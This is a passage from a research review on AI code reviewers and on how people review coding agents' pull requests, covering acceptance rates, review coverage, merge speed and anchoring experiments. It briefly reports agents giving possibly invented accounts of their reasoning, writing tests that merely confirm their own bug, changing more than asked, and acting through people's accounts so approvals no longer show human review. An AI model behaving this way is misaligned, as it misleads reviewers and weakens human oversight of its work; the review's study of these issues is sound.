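Checking whether the code changed avoids some of these problems. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Atlassian did this for its own AI reviewer. The study counted a comment as successful if engineers changed the commented lines and dealt with the issue in the next commit. AI comments succeeded 38.70% of the time and human comments 44.45%. These figures cover less than a week in July 2025, although the tool had been running for about a year by then.

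The gap is small partly because of the tool's design. Its last step is a filter that Atlassian trained on more than 50,000 of the tool's earlier comments, each labeled by whether it led to a change. The filter removes new comments that resemble those that didn't. This should save engineers time, and it raises the share of comments that lead to changes even if the reviewer gets no better at finding defects. The filter could also hide true warnings that people tend to dismiss, such as the concurrency errors that Coverity's customers found hard to understand.

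Programmers acted on AI comments much less often in a study of older tools. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, looked at AI reviewers that projects can add to GitHub as automated jobs, mostly running OpenAI models. They used one language model to pick out the comments that contained a specific suggestion and another to judge whether later changes to the file had carried it out. Across four tools, between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments led to such a change, compared with 60.0% of human comments in the same projects over the same periods.

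Vague comments explain only a small part of the gap. Even among comments with a specific suggestion, between about 1% and 25% of those from the AI tools led to a change, against about 75% of those from people. The most widely used tool reviewed each changed file as a whole and put its comments at the end of the file, and about 40% of them contained no specific suggestion. The other three tools made fewer such comments. The best of the four commented on particular blocks of lines, as a human reviewer would. Cynthia and colleagues likewise found that programmers were more likely to accept comments that included replacement code, and less likely to act on long and complicated ones.

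The rates for human comments vary much less: 44% at Atlassian, 57% in Zhong and colleagues' projects, and 60% in this study. A colleague's comment may be a question or praise, or the author may have good reasons to disagree with it. The realistic standard for an AI reviewer is therefore well below 100%.

### Why programmers say no

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied programmers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular commercial AI reviewer. They classified the replies with a language model, which they had first checked against their own reading of 297 replies. Programmers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%. The other 7.3% led to a discussion with colleagues.

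But only 31,073 of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments, about 9%, had received a reply. A programmer who agrees with a comment can just fix the code, while one who disagrees may want to explain why. Replies may therefore make the tool look less useful than it is. They also leave out programmers who ignored a comment without replying, so the true acceptance rate could be higher or lower than 36.4%.

The programmers' explanations are more informative than the rate. In 43.3% of the rejections, the problem did not exist. In one case, CodeRabbit flagged a web page that might go on loading results forever. The programmer replied that the loop would end because the server determines whether there is another page of results. The safeguard was outside the flagged code, as with the possible crash in the refund function.

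In another 42% of rejections, the comment was valid but the programmer did not want it. One such comment asked for error handling in a function that was still a prototype. Most of the remaining rejected comments made suggestions outside the scope of the change. False alarms therefore made up about 24% of all the comments that got a reply, less than half the rejection rate. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) also warns against treating the rejection rate as a false-positive rate.

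The acceptance rate for CodeRabbit's comments rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. Over the same period, the share of rejections due to invalid comments fell, while the share due to valid but unwanted comments grew. CodeRabbit's ability to read code seems to have improved faster than its ability to work out what the programmer intends. Comments about how the code behaves were still more likely to be invalid (36%) than comments about maintainability (25%).

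### The companies' own figures

Cursor, which sells an AI reviewer called Bugbot, has published a comparison with five competitors. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, used a language model to judge whether programmers had addressed each comment by the time they merged the pull request. The comparison covered public projects only. Three of the products also appear in Cynthia and colleagues' study:

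| AI reviewer | Threads marked resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | Comments addressed before merging (Zhao) |
|---|---|---|
| **Copilot** | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| **Cursor** | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| **Codex** | 54.8% | 45.1% |

Copilot leads Cursor by about six points in one column and trails it by 31 in the other. The studies used different projects and perhaps different versions of the products, so the measure doesn't explain the whole reversal. Cursor also has an interest in the result. A team choosing a reviewer could not safely rely on either ranking.

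Zhao also reports that programmers resolved 52% of the bugs Bugbot reported when it left beta testing in July 2025, and calls the rest false positives. The replies to CodeRabbit suggest that many of the unresolved reports may have been about real problems that programmers had reasons not to fix.

The AI laboratories report good results among their own staff. OpenAI's programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its AI reviewer's comments, according to a case study by the software company ZenML, and Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. At Anthropic, engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. Anthropic's AI reviewer reported issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review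 comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool.

Anthropic's 1% is far lower than the false-alarm rates in the other studies, but it depends on engineers marking findings as wrong. Atlassian asked its engineers to rate comments with a thumbs up or down and found that they rarely did. The low rate could mean that the findings are nearly always right, or that engineers skip the wrong ones without marking them. The rise from 16% to 54% shows that the tool comments on many changes that used to pass without substantive comment, but it doesn't measure how many of those comments prevented a failure.

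OpenAI's figure is easier to compare with the rest because it counts changes to code. It is higher than Atlassian's 38.70%, but it comes from a newer model and from programmers at the company that built the reviewer.

### The defects nobody reported

None of these rates accounts for the defects that a reviewer misses. In the earlier example with 20 defects, programmers acted on nine of 16 reports, or 56%, and 11 defects escaped. A more cautious reviewer might file only three reports, all correct, and the programmers might fix all three defects. Its rate would be 100%, but 17 defects would escape.

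A company that chooses or tunes a reviewer by how often people act on its comments may end up with a cautious one. Atlassian's researchers came closer to measuring what their tool misses by running it on 1,468 past pull requests and comparing its output with 2,894 comments by human reviewers. The tool made at least one comment that matched a human one in both place and meaning in only 7% of the pull requests. Many of the human comments were probably not about defects, and the tool may have found problems that people had overlooked. But the test shows that a tool can have a respectable share of its comments accepted and still miss most of what human reviewers would have said.

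### Audits of existing code

Programmers can also have AI review code that has been in use for years. No author is waiting to merge a change, and the maintainers can check each finding before they touch the code. They say whether a problem is real, so nobody has to infer it from a click or an edited line. Any defect they confirm is also an escaped defect, since it got past whatever reviews and tests the project had.

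In early 2026, the maintainers of two Linux storage programs used Claude Opus 4.6 to review about 100,000 lines of C code. Some of the code dated from 2008, and the projects already used tests and static analysis. The maintainers fixed more than 200 problems. The largest group, 41, involved mishandled resources, mostly memory that the program failed to release. Many were in error-handling code, which is hard to test automatically. Another 27 were mistakes in spelling, grammar or documentation, so the total is not a count of serious bugs.

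The model seemed to stop after a certain number of issues, so the maintainers found more by running it again after fixing those. By the last runs, it was finding almost no new real problems, and false alarms and trivial complaints outnumbered them. The results also depended on the wording of the request. When asked simply for a code review, the model praised one of the programs and reported no critical issues, but when asked to report any bugs it found, it listed 16 in the same program, three of them serious. It did not review the projects' tests until the maintainers explicitly asked it to.

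The maintainers also tried the model on two security holes they already knew about. The program ran with full control over the computer, and two of its functions failed to check whether the user had permission to call them. Two experienced developers had missed this when they reviewed the original change, and the model missed it too in its first two general reviews. It found both holes on the third attempt, after the maintainers told it to concentrate on security, but they gave that instruction knowing what kind of fault they hoped it would find.

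## What do people do when they review an agent's changes?

When a coding agent writes a change, the reviewer takes over some work that a human author would usually do before asking for review. The reviewer may have to work out what the change was for, check whether its tests prove anything, run the program, and ask the agent to correct its work. Project histories record only some of this, which is one reason studies of the same pull requests disagree about how much reviewing people do.

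### The reviewer's task

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks an agent to "add refunds for returns within 30 days". The agent writes the refund function, including the mistake on line 9, and adds three tests. In the first, a customer who returns an order after 10 days gets the full price back. In the second, a customer who returns it after 45 days gets nothing. In the third, a customer who returns it on the 30th day also gets nothing. All three pass, because the third repeats the mistake in the code.

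The reviewer has to work out what the shop wanted, because the request left it unclear whether the 30th day counts and the agent picked one reading. A colleague who had written the function could say whether they had checked the policy. An agent will answer the same question, but *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's record of its reasoning may be invented. It is safer for the reviewer to look up the policy or ask the developer who made the request.

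The agent's description of a change gives reviewers limited help. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* that pull requests made with the agent Claude Code had a median description of 355 words, against 56 for the same developers' pull requests without it. The extra length doesn't make the descriptions more faithful. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents' descriptions matched the commits in the pull request slightly less closely than people's did (similarity of 0.86 against 0.88), although agents wrote better messages for single commits. Even a description that matched the code perfectly would not expose the refund error, because it would accurately describe the wrong rule.

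The tests need the same care. A reviewer who only sees that all three pass learns only that the code does what the agent expected. To find the error, they have to compare the third test's expected result with the policy, or run the function themselves with a delivery date exactly 30 days ago and check the result.

Reviewers sometimes need to know about parts of the project outside the change. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) studied 92,042 comments that people made on agent-written pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing part of the project that the change didn't touch. In one, an agent had updated the documentation for a data tool, and the reviewer pointed out that people more commonly used a different version of the function, defined in another file. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's method only recognises explicit names and misses many of those.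 Such comments were more common in larger projects, and Farrag found a similar pattern for human-written code.

When reviewers find a problem, they can fix it themselves or tell the agent to do it. A comment such as "@copilot include the 30th day, and correct the test" starts another round, in which the agent changes the code and the reviewer reads the new version. The reviewer needs to check more than the lines they asked the agent to change, since it may have altered something else. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on agents' code than on code written by people.

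Many developers intervene before there is a pull request to review. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Developers also intervened because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only about a third intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command.

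### How many agent-written changes get a human review?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the reviews on 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests that most of the studies in this section use. It found no recorded review on 61.38% of the pull requests and only AI reviews on another 22.6%. People had visibly taken part in reviewing 15.9%.

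It would be easy to conclude that people wave agents' code through. But some projects leave few review comments on anyone's code, so Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects:

| | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| **Any recorded review** | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| **Only AI reviewed** | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| **Only people reviewed** | 5.7% | 16.5% |
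| **Both reviewed** | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| **Any human reviewer** | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these projects, agent-written pull requests were slightly more likely than human-written ones to get a review, and people took part about equally often in both. The very low overall rate comes from the other projects in the dataset, where about 74% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. Those projects have no human-written pull requests in the sample, so the data can't show whether they treat human authors differently.

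*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) also found that whether an agent's pull request draws a review or comment depends heavily on the project. Its statistical model attributes about 77% of the variation to differences between projects. Of the 392 projects in its main comparison, 285 had received pull requests from only one agent, so a study that pools all the projects can't easily separate the habits of an agent's users from those of the projects they work on.

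Duma and colleagues found the larger difference in how people review. People were about three times as likely to review without an AI reviewer when the code was human-written as when it was agent-written. On agent-written pull requests, 25.9% of human comments were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones.

Duma and colleagues identified these commands with a set of text patterns, such as an agent's name followed by "fix", "run" or "rebase". The patterns agreed with the researchers' own reading of 800 comments 96.5% of the time, but they don't measure how carefully the person had read the code. "@copilot fix the failing test" counts as steering even though it requires no knowledge of the change, and so does "@copilot fix line 9, the 30th day counts", which only somebody who has found a defect could write. Even "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") counts as ordinary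 human review.

Excluding steering and messages to automated tools, people made about 43 comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. This gap may overstate the loss of discussion because the count includes short replies such as "done" and "thanks", which human authors often write and agents' pull requests may not need. The researchers also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

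A pull request without comments may still have been reviewed, since a maintainer can read every line and approve the change silently. Duma and colleagues couldn't tell a silent approval from no review, so they counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed. The dataset also covers an early period, before the fall in unreviewed merges that Agarwal and colleagues found.

### Merges that take less than a minute

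Some silent merges happen too quickly for anyone to have read the code after the pull request opened. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written pull requests in AIDev were merged in under a minute. These pull requests were smaller than the rest, with a median of 68 changed lines compared with 104, and they touched important configuration files less often.

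Nearly all of the instant merges came from one agent. They made up 42.9% of the pull requests written with OpenAI's Codex, but only 2.9% of those written with Claude, 1.0% with Devin and 0.1% with Copilot. This gap is more likely to come from how people use the tools than from Codex being much better at writing code that needs no discussion. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, as Farrag describes, while pull requests written with Codex or Claude Code appear under the developer's account. A developer who has already watched Codex work and read its changes may open the pull request only as a formality and merge it immediately.

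If so, the review happened before the public record began. It was also done by the person who had asked for the change, and Agarwal and colleagues ran into the problem of whether such a review counts as independent. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology company where agents acted through people's accounts, so a recorded approval was no longer clear evidence of human review.

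*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that 9.6% of agents' pull requests merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. People already know their own code when they open a pull request, so the gap is a reason to find out what developers do before they submit agents' work, but it isn't enough to show that they don't check it.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the histories of 364 merged agent-written pull requests. In 79.1%, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a change or made one. In 7.7%, the agent revised its code after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 7.7%, the reviewer added commits. The rest were unclear. Reviewers mostly intervened because of missing tests, the setup of automatic checks and the project's conventions.

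The agents differed here as they did in merging speed. Reviewers had visibly influenced 29 of the 49 merged pull requests from Copilot, 25 of 107 from Devin and one of 167 from Codex. Peralta and colleagues think the differences reflect the projects as well as the agents, since some projects have stricter checks and expect more rounds of review.

Peralta and colleagues describe 9,799 of 11,048 pull requests from AIDev, or 89%, as "human-reviewed". Duma and colleagues, who also used AIDev, found a visible human reviewer on only 16% of all the agent-written pull requests they counted. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Peralta and colleagues started with closed pull requests in more popular projects and removed those that only bots had reviewed. They seem to have kept those that nobody had reviewed, since a third of the rejected ones they read had neither a comment nor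 a failed check. "Human-reviewed" in their study is therefore closer to "not reviewed only by a bot", and the 16% is the better guide to how often a person left a visible review.

### What happens to the changes

Watanabe and colleagues compared acceptance rates for 567 pull requests made with Claude Code and 567 made without it, matching them by author and project. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Since the same people submitted both, the gap can't simply be due to agents having less skilled users. But the tasks differed. Developers used Claude Code more for tests, documentation and reorganising existing code, and 39.9% of its pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the others. The Claude Code pull requests also date from February to April 2025, the first two months after its release, so the rates are weak evidence about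 current agents.

Projects sometimes reject an agent's changes for reasons other than the quality of the code. They closed 92 of the Claude Code pull requests without merging them, and 59 of these had no explanation. Five were opened only to run the project's automatic checks, and others had become outdated or were too large to review. Peralta and colleagues found a clear failure by the agent, such as code that didn't pass the tests, in 35.7% of 353 rejections. Another 31.2% were due to duplicates, inactivity and similar causes, and the remaining third had no visible reason.

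Among merged pull requests, nearly the same share needed no further commits after submission, 54.9% with Claude Code and 58.5% without. The amount of work developers did to revise the rest was not measurably different either. Of the 214 Claude Code pull requests that were revised, 47.7% needed bug fixes, 29.0% documentation changes, 27.1% reorganising and 23.4% style fixes, with some needing more than one of these.

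Many of the bug fixes concerned error handling. In one case, the agent's program issued a warning when it failed to read or write a file but carried on, possibly with corrupted data. The revised program stopped instead. A reviewer who runs the code only once can miss this kind of fault, because the program works normally until a file operation fails.

Claude Code helped to write the corrections in 41.1% of the revised pull requests, so developers were often directing the agent to fix its code instead of fixing it by hand. Watanabe and colleagues counted everything after the first commit as a revision, including work the developer did before anyone else had looked at the code. These figures therefore measure how much the code changed before merging, and the share of those changes that a reviewer prompted is unknown.

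People may also continue working on an agent's change in a later pull request. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) studied references between pull requests and found that 59% of the references people made to agents' pull requests were to build on them. The agents' pull requests that others referred to had involved more discussion and taken longer to decide. Counting comments on the original pull request can therefore miss some of this work.

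### Can a project tell which changes will be costly?

Dao and colleagues argue that agents' pull requests fall into two groups. In the first, the agent does a narrow task and the project merges it at once. In the second, a reviewer asks for changes and the agent never submits a satisfactory version, which wastes the reviewer's time. They call the second outcome "ghosting", and count it when a project rejects a pull request that a person has commented on and no new commit follows for more than 14 days.

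The instant merges are common, but ghosting is rare by this definition, affecting about 90 (3.8%) of the 2,364 pull requests with human feedback. That does not support the paper's claim that agents "frequently fail" when a reviewer asks for changes. The definition leaves out pull requests that are still open and forgotten, so the true rate may be higher. The agent may not be to blame, since a developer often has to tell it to continue. Watanabe and colleagues describe a pull request that a project closed automatically after the human contributor failed to respond to concerns about the code.

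Dao and colleagues also trained a model to predict which pull requests would take the most effort to review, defined as the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. The model used only information available when a pull request opens, such as the number of changed lines and the types of file. Given one pull request from the top fifth and one from the rest, it ranked the first one higher about 96% of the time. If maintainers looked at only the fifth of pull requests with the highest predicted effort, they would find 69% of those that actually took the most effort.

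*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset and similar information but concluded that review effort is hard to predict. Its models explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in the time to merge.

These results are compatible because the tasks are different. Dao and colleagues predicted which changes would attract a lot of discussion. Their data included thousands of changes that were merged instantly with hardly any discussion, which are probably easy to rank last. Pansuriya and colleagues tried to predict the number of comments or hours, which also depends on who is available and how busy they are. They also included human-written pull requests. Dao and colleagues' accuracy fell from 96% to 83% when they tested the model on projects it had not seen, so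 part of its success came from learning patterns specific to the projects it was trained on.

Even the acceptance rate depends on which pull requests a study includes. About 61% of the closed agent-written pull requests were merged in the popular projects Peralta and colleagues studied, compared with 92% in Pansuriya and colleagues' mix of human and agent work. Because so many in the second dataset were merged, always predicting "merged" gets almost the same F1 score as Pansuriya and colleagues' best model.

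Predicting effort can help a project organise its queue, but the prediction shouldn't determine which changes get a careful reading. Dao and colleagues suggest fast-tracking simple fixes, and their model relies heavily on size. The refund function is only 11 lines long, so it would probably go through the fast track even though it wrongly denies customers refunds on the 30th day.

### What reviewers say they do

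Reviewers themselves say that they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes, with small adjustments to the wording where an answer mentioned the author:

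| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| **High or very high initial trust in the code** | 15.5% | 52.7% |
| **Usually approve after reasoning through the critical cases themselves** | 55.2% | 28.5% |
| **Usually approve because tests cover the risky behaviour** | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| **Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain** | 43.9% | 19.4% |
| **Approve but note the uncertainty** | 5.5% | 19.8% |
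| **Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic** | 65.0% | 52.1% |
| **Ask for clarification about difficult logic** | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| **Rewrite some of the logic to check it** | 20.5% | 11.1% |

Of the respondents, 64.9% trusted AI-written code less at the outset, 24.3% trusted it the same amount and 10.9% trusted it more. People who had reviewed many AI-written changes were only slightly less suspicious than those who had reviewed few.

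Respondents use tests more on AI-written code but are less willing to approve a change because of them. The agent's third refund test shows how these answers can be consistent. Running it helps a reviewer learn how the function treats the 30th day, but a pass is no reason to approve the function. Respondents also said they would give higher priority to running the code themselves, which moved up about one place in a ranking of eight review activities. Reading the description to understand the purpose moved down by about the same amount.

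Among the 158 people who said AI-written changes were harder to approve, the most common reason was missing knowledge of the project (40.5%), followed by unclear intent (29.7%), the lack of someone who could answer for the code (29.7%), and code that looked right but wasn't (29.1%). The difference from reviewing human-written code is mainly in which checking methods respondents choose, since they did not report using more of them.

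The survey relies on self-reports, which Rahman and colleagues are careful not to treat as a record of behaviour. Respondents also answered about both kinds of code together, which may have encouraged them to emphasise the difference. Some of the answers agree with what researchers have observed. Respondents said they ask for clarification less often when AI wrote the code, and human reviewers in the projects Zhong and colleagues studied also asked fewer questions about agents' code. The lower acceptance rate for Claude Code pull requests is also consistent with stricter reviewing, although it could equally mean that the code was worse.

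Merge times are harder to reconcile with the survey. If reviewers blocked uncertain changes more than twice as often, agents' pull requests should take noticeably longer to merge. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, the median time to merge was 1.23 hours with Claude Code and 1.04 hours without it, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Agents' pull requests are also more likely to merge within two minutes without a comment, contrary to what the stated intentions would suggest.

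The survey answers and the recorded behaviour could differ for innocent reasons. The survey question covered only changes that the reviewer could not fully verify in time, which may be a small minority. Reviewers may also have run the code on their own computers, which leaves no trace on GitHub. And most of the recorded behaviour is from 2025, while the survey appeared in October 2026. But applying a high standard to a queue of pull requests takes much longer than describing one in a questionnaire. The survey is therefore good evidence of what reviewers believe they need before approving an agent's code, but much weaker evidence that they wait until they have it.

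### Directing attention by risk

Reviewers who don't know which parts of an agent's change to trust may feel they have to read all of it equally closely. Heander and colleagues worked with 17 practitioners to design a review process that would help reviewers decide where to look. In the first workshop, participants listed 64 difficulties with reviewing AI-written changes across several files, sorted them into four groups and voted on which were dangerous. Questions of trust received 12 of the 17 votes. One complaint was that agents present every part of a change with the same confidence, however likely it is to be wrong.

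Seven of the practitioners returned to sketch a solution, which has three levels. Suppose the shop's agent has changed ten files in order to add refunds, and has also renamed the delivery date throughout the program. The process would go like this:

1. **Overview.** The reviewer sees a diagram of the affected parts of the program and a guided explanation of the agent's choices. They learn that the change contains a renaming as well as the refund rule.
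2. **File analysis.** The tool marks the risk of each file and line, based on how often people have changed it in the past. It treats a line that has hardly ever changed as riskier to alter. A second AI system, the "judge", looks for bugs and security problems and marks them with red, yellow or green lights. A "security cage" limits what the agent can do on the reviewer's computer.
3. **Code review in chunks.** The tool divides the change into the smallest sets of edits that work by themselves. The renaming would be one chunk, even though it is spread over many files, and the refund rule another. Each chunk links to the part of the request that led to it.

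The third level could make the refund error easier to see, because the reviewer would see "within 30 days" and `days < 30` side by side. They would still need to know or look up the shop's policy. The risk marks might help less, since a newly written function has no history of changes. The judge can be wrong in the same ways as any AI reviewer, and Heander and colleagues advise presenting its findings as places to look, not as verdicts. If reviewers skip whatever has a green light, they will miss any errors the judge missed there.

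Designers then built a prototype, and the researchers showed a video of it to developers in an online survey. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses because they appeared to come from language models. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 72% said they would use such a tool, 63% expected it to reduce the effort of reviewing and 52% expected it to make judging trustworthiness easier. They liked the division into chunks best and were most doubtful about the security cage, which some thought belonged in the agent's settings. About a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, and none had used the prototype to review code, so the ratings measure the appeal of the idea more than its effect on reviewing.

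## How does AI involvement change what a human reviewer notices?

The risk marks in Heander and colleagues' prototype steer a reviewer towards some lines, which may leave less attention for the rest. An AI reviewer's comments, or knowing that an AI wrote the code, could have the same effect. Researchers have tested both in experiments where reviewers see the same code and only the comments or the authorship label differ. The label alone seems to have little effect. Comments probably have more, but the main evidence is one small experiment with GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

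### Believing that an AI wrote the code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested how believing that code is AI-generated affects reviewers by misleading them about who wrote it. They used human-written Python code from two open-source projects, all written before ChatGPT and Copilot came out, and planted faults and signs of poor design in it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four files of about 77 lines, spending up to ten minutes on each. In two of the files, a highlighted comment attributed one or two passages to a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried this label for some participants and not for others.

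An eye tracker recorded fixations (when the eye rests on one spot for more than a fifth of a second) and saccades (the jumps between them). When code was labelled, participants looked at it for about 15 seconds (60%) longer if it was a complicated passage of 25 lines, and about five seconds (a third) longer if it was six lines with nested conditions. The label made almost no difference for short, simple passages. It also did not change the length of the jumps. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of careful line-by-line reading, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not examine it more thoroughly.

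The extra time may matter more than that suggests. A reviewer can move through code in the same small steps but stop longer at each one, and Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. They didn't measure whether their own participants found the planted faults, so nobody knows whether the extra seconds helped. Distrust of AI may not fully explain the extra time. The label included a prompt, which 14 participants used, some by going back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. Reviewers might also look longer at human-written code if it had a written requirement above it.

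In interviews, 20 participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 had looked for different faults in the labelled code, depending on what they expected of AI. One test manager trusted AI's logic more than a person's and focused on code quality, while participants who trusted AI less focused on the logic. In the refund function, a reviewer like the test manager might notice the unused currency on line 3 but miss the wrong comparison on line 9. An average across all reviewers would hide these differences.

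*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment at Microsoft. In late 2025, each of 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, for 1,788 reviews in all. For each piece, the researchers randomly chose whether the commit message said the author had used AI, and whether the author appeared as a junior or a principal engineer. The participants rated the code's quality, readability and security, and the author's competence.

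Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. The estimated change in the author's perceived competence was a drop of 0.03 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). When the same code appeared to come from a junior engineer, participants rated it as worse, harder to read and less secure, and they rated the author's competence 0.18 lower. Neither the AI disclosure nor the seniority label affected how many comments participants wrote.

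Butler and colleagues discuss three earlier studies that found a penalty for using AI. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on work ranging from analytics to creative writing, in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. Gai and colleagues found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves, and only 41% of the staff had adopted it. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code, so the penalty may fade as the tools become familiar.

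The third study, by Huang and colleagues, predates large language models. Software engineers in it rejected patches more often when they were labeled as machine-written. That machine worked alone, whereas Microsoft's participants were judging a person who had used AI as a tool. A coding agent that opens its own pull request is closer to the machine in Huang's study, so the Microsoft result doesn't rule out that reviewers penalize agents.

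Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the disclosure, since the researchers did not check whether each participant noticed it. At least some did, because the engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the disclosure, compared with seven of 236 on code without it. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the reported results cover ratings and the number of comments, not how many bugs people found.

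Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, came closer to measuring mistakes. Their 385 participants each reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was right or wrong, and whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. Participants accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions and didn't clearly alter the effect of complexity.

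These results seem inconsistent with the strong distrust that reviewers express in surveys. One reason may be that reviewers don't always know what influences them. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% reported doing so.

### Seeing the AI's comments first

Suppose an AI reviewer has already commented on the unused currency and the SQL injection in lines 3 and 4 of the refund function when a colleague opens the pull request. The colleague checks both problems, agrees with the comments and approves the change once the programmer has dealt with them, but misses the bug on line 9, which still denies refunds on the 30th day. This is an example of anchoring, because the colleague focused mainly on what the AI had already pointed out.

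Anchoring overlaps with automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to act on wrong advice. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

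The most direct test in code review is by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They took six small programs, each in a Java and a Python version, and planted 48 issues in them. Most of the issues (78% in Java and 64% in Python) concerned maintainability, and the rest were faults in how the program worked. The analysis covered 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience, in three conditions with 24 reviews each:

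- In the manual condition, developers reviewed the program without help.
- In the GPT-4 condition, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own.
- In the complete condition, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written it, but they had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers that it was automatic.

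| | Manual | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted issues already in the review supplied** | None supplied | 42% on average | 100% |
| **Planted issues in the developer's final review** | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| **All issues reported, on average** | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| **Different lines with a comment, all reviews together** | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| **Average time** | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
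| **Average confidence, out of 5** | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews made the developers' final reviews longer but did not raise the share of planted issues they found. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that developers found by themselves averaged 1.8, and other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. One planted bug that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

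GPT-4's reviews also saved no time. Assisted reviews took longer on average, although the differences were not statistically significant. Developers had to read the comments and check them against the code, even when every comment was right.

Tufano and colleagues think the supplied comments biased the developers, who added hardly any planted issues to those GPT-4 had already listed. If the developers had kept the 42% and then found half of the rest, they would have ended with about 71%:

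0.42 + (1 − 0.42) × 0.50 = 0.71

However, this calculation assumes that GPT-4 and the developers found issues independently. GPT-4 may have found mainly easy issues, which the developers would have noticed anyway. If they would have noticed everything GPT-4 found, the expected result is 50% even without any bias.

The better evidence for anchoring is where the developers commented. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in each condition, but developers who started from GPT-4's review tended to comment on the same lines as each other more than those who worked alone. On one program, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two had mentioned, while three who started from GPT-4's review raised three such issues.

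The effect of reading the same AI comments matters most to teams that assign two reviewers to a risky change. If each reviewer independently finds half the defects, together they find 75%, but if both read the same AI comments first and so find the same half, the total stays at 50%.

An earlier comment can also help a reviewer find bugs. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without comments from other reviewers. The comments helped them find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. An AI comment about a missing check in one function could remind a reviewer to look for missing checks elsewhere.

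The complete condition gives some idea of what happens as AI reviewers improve. Developers kept virtually all the planted issues on the list in their final reviews. But every comment on the list was right, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected wrong ones.

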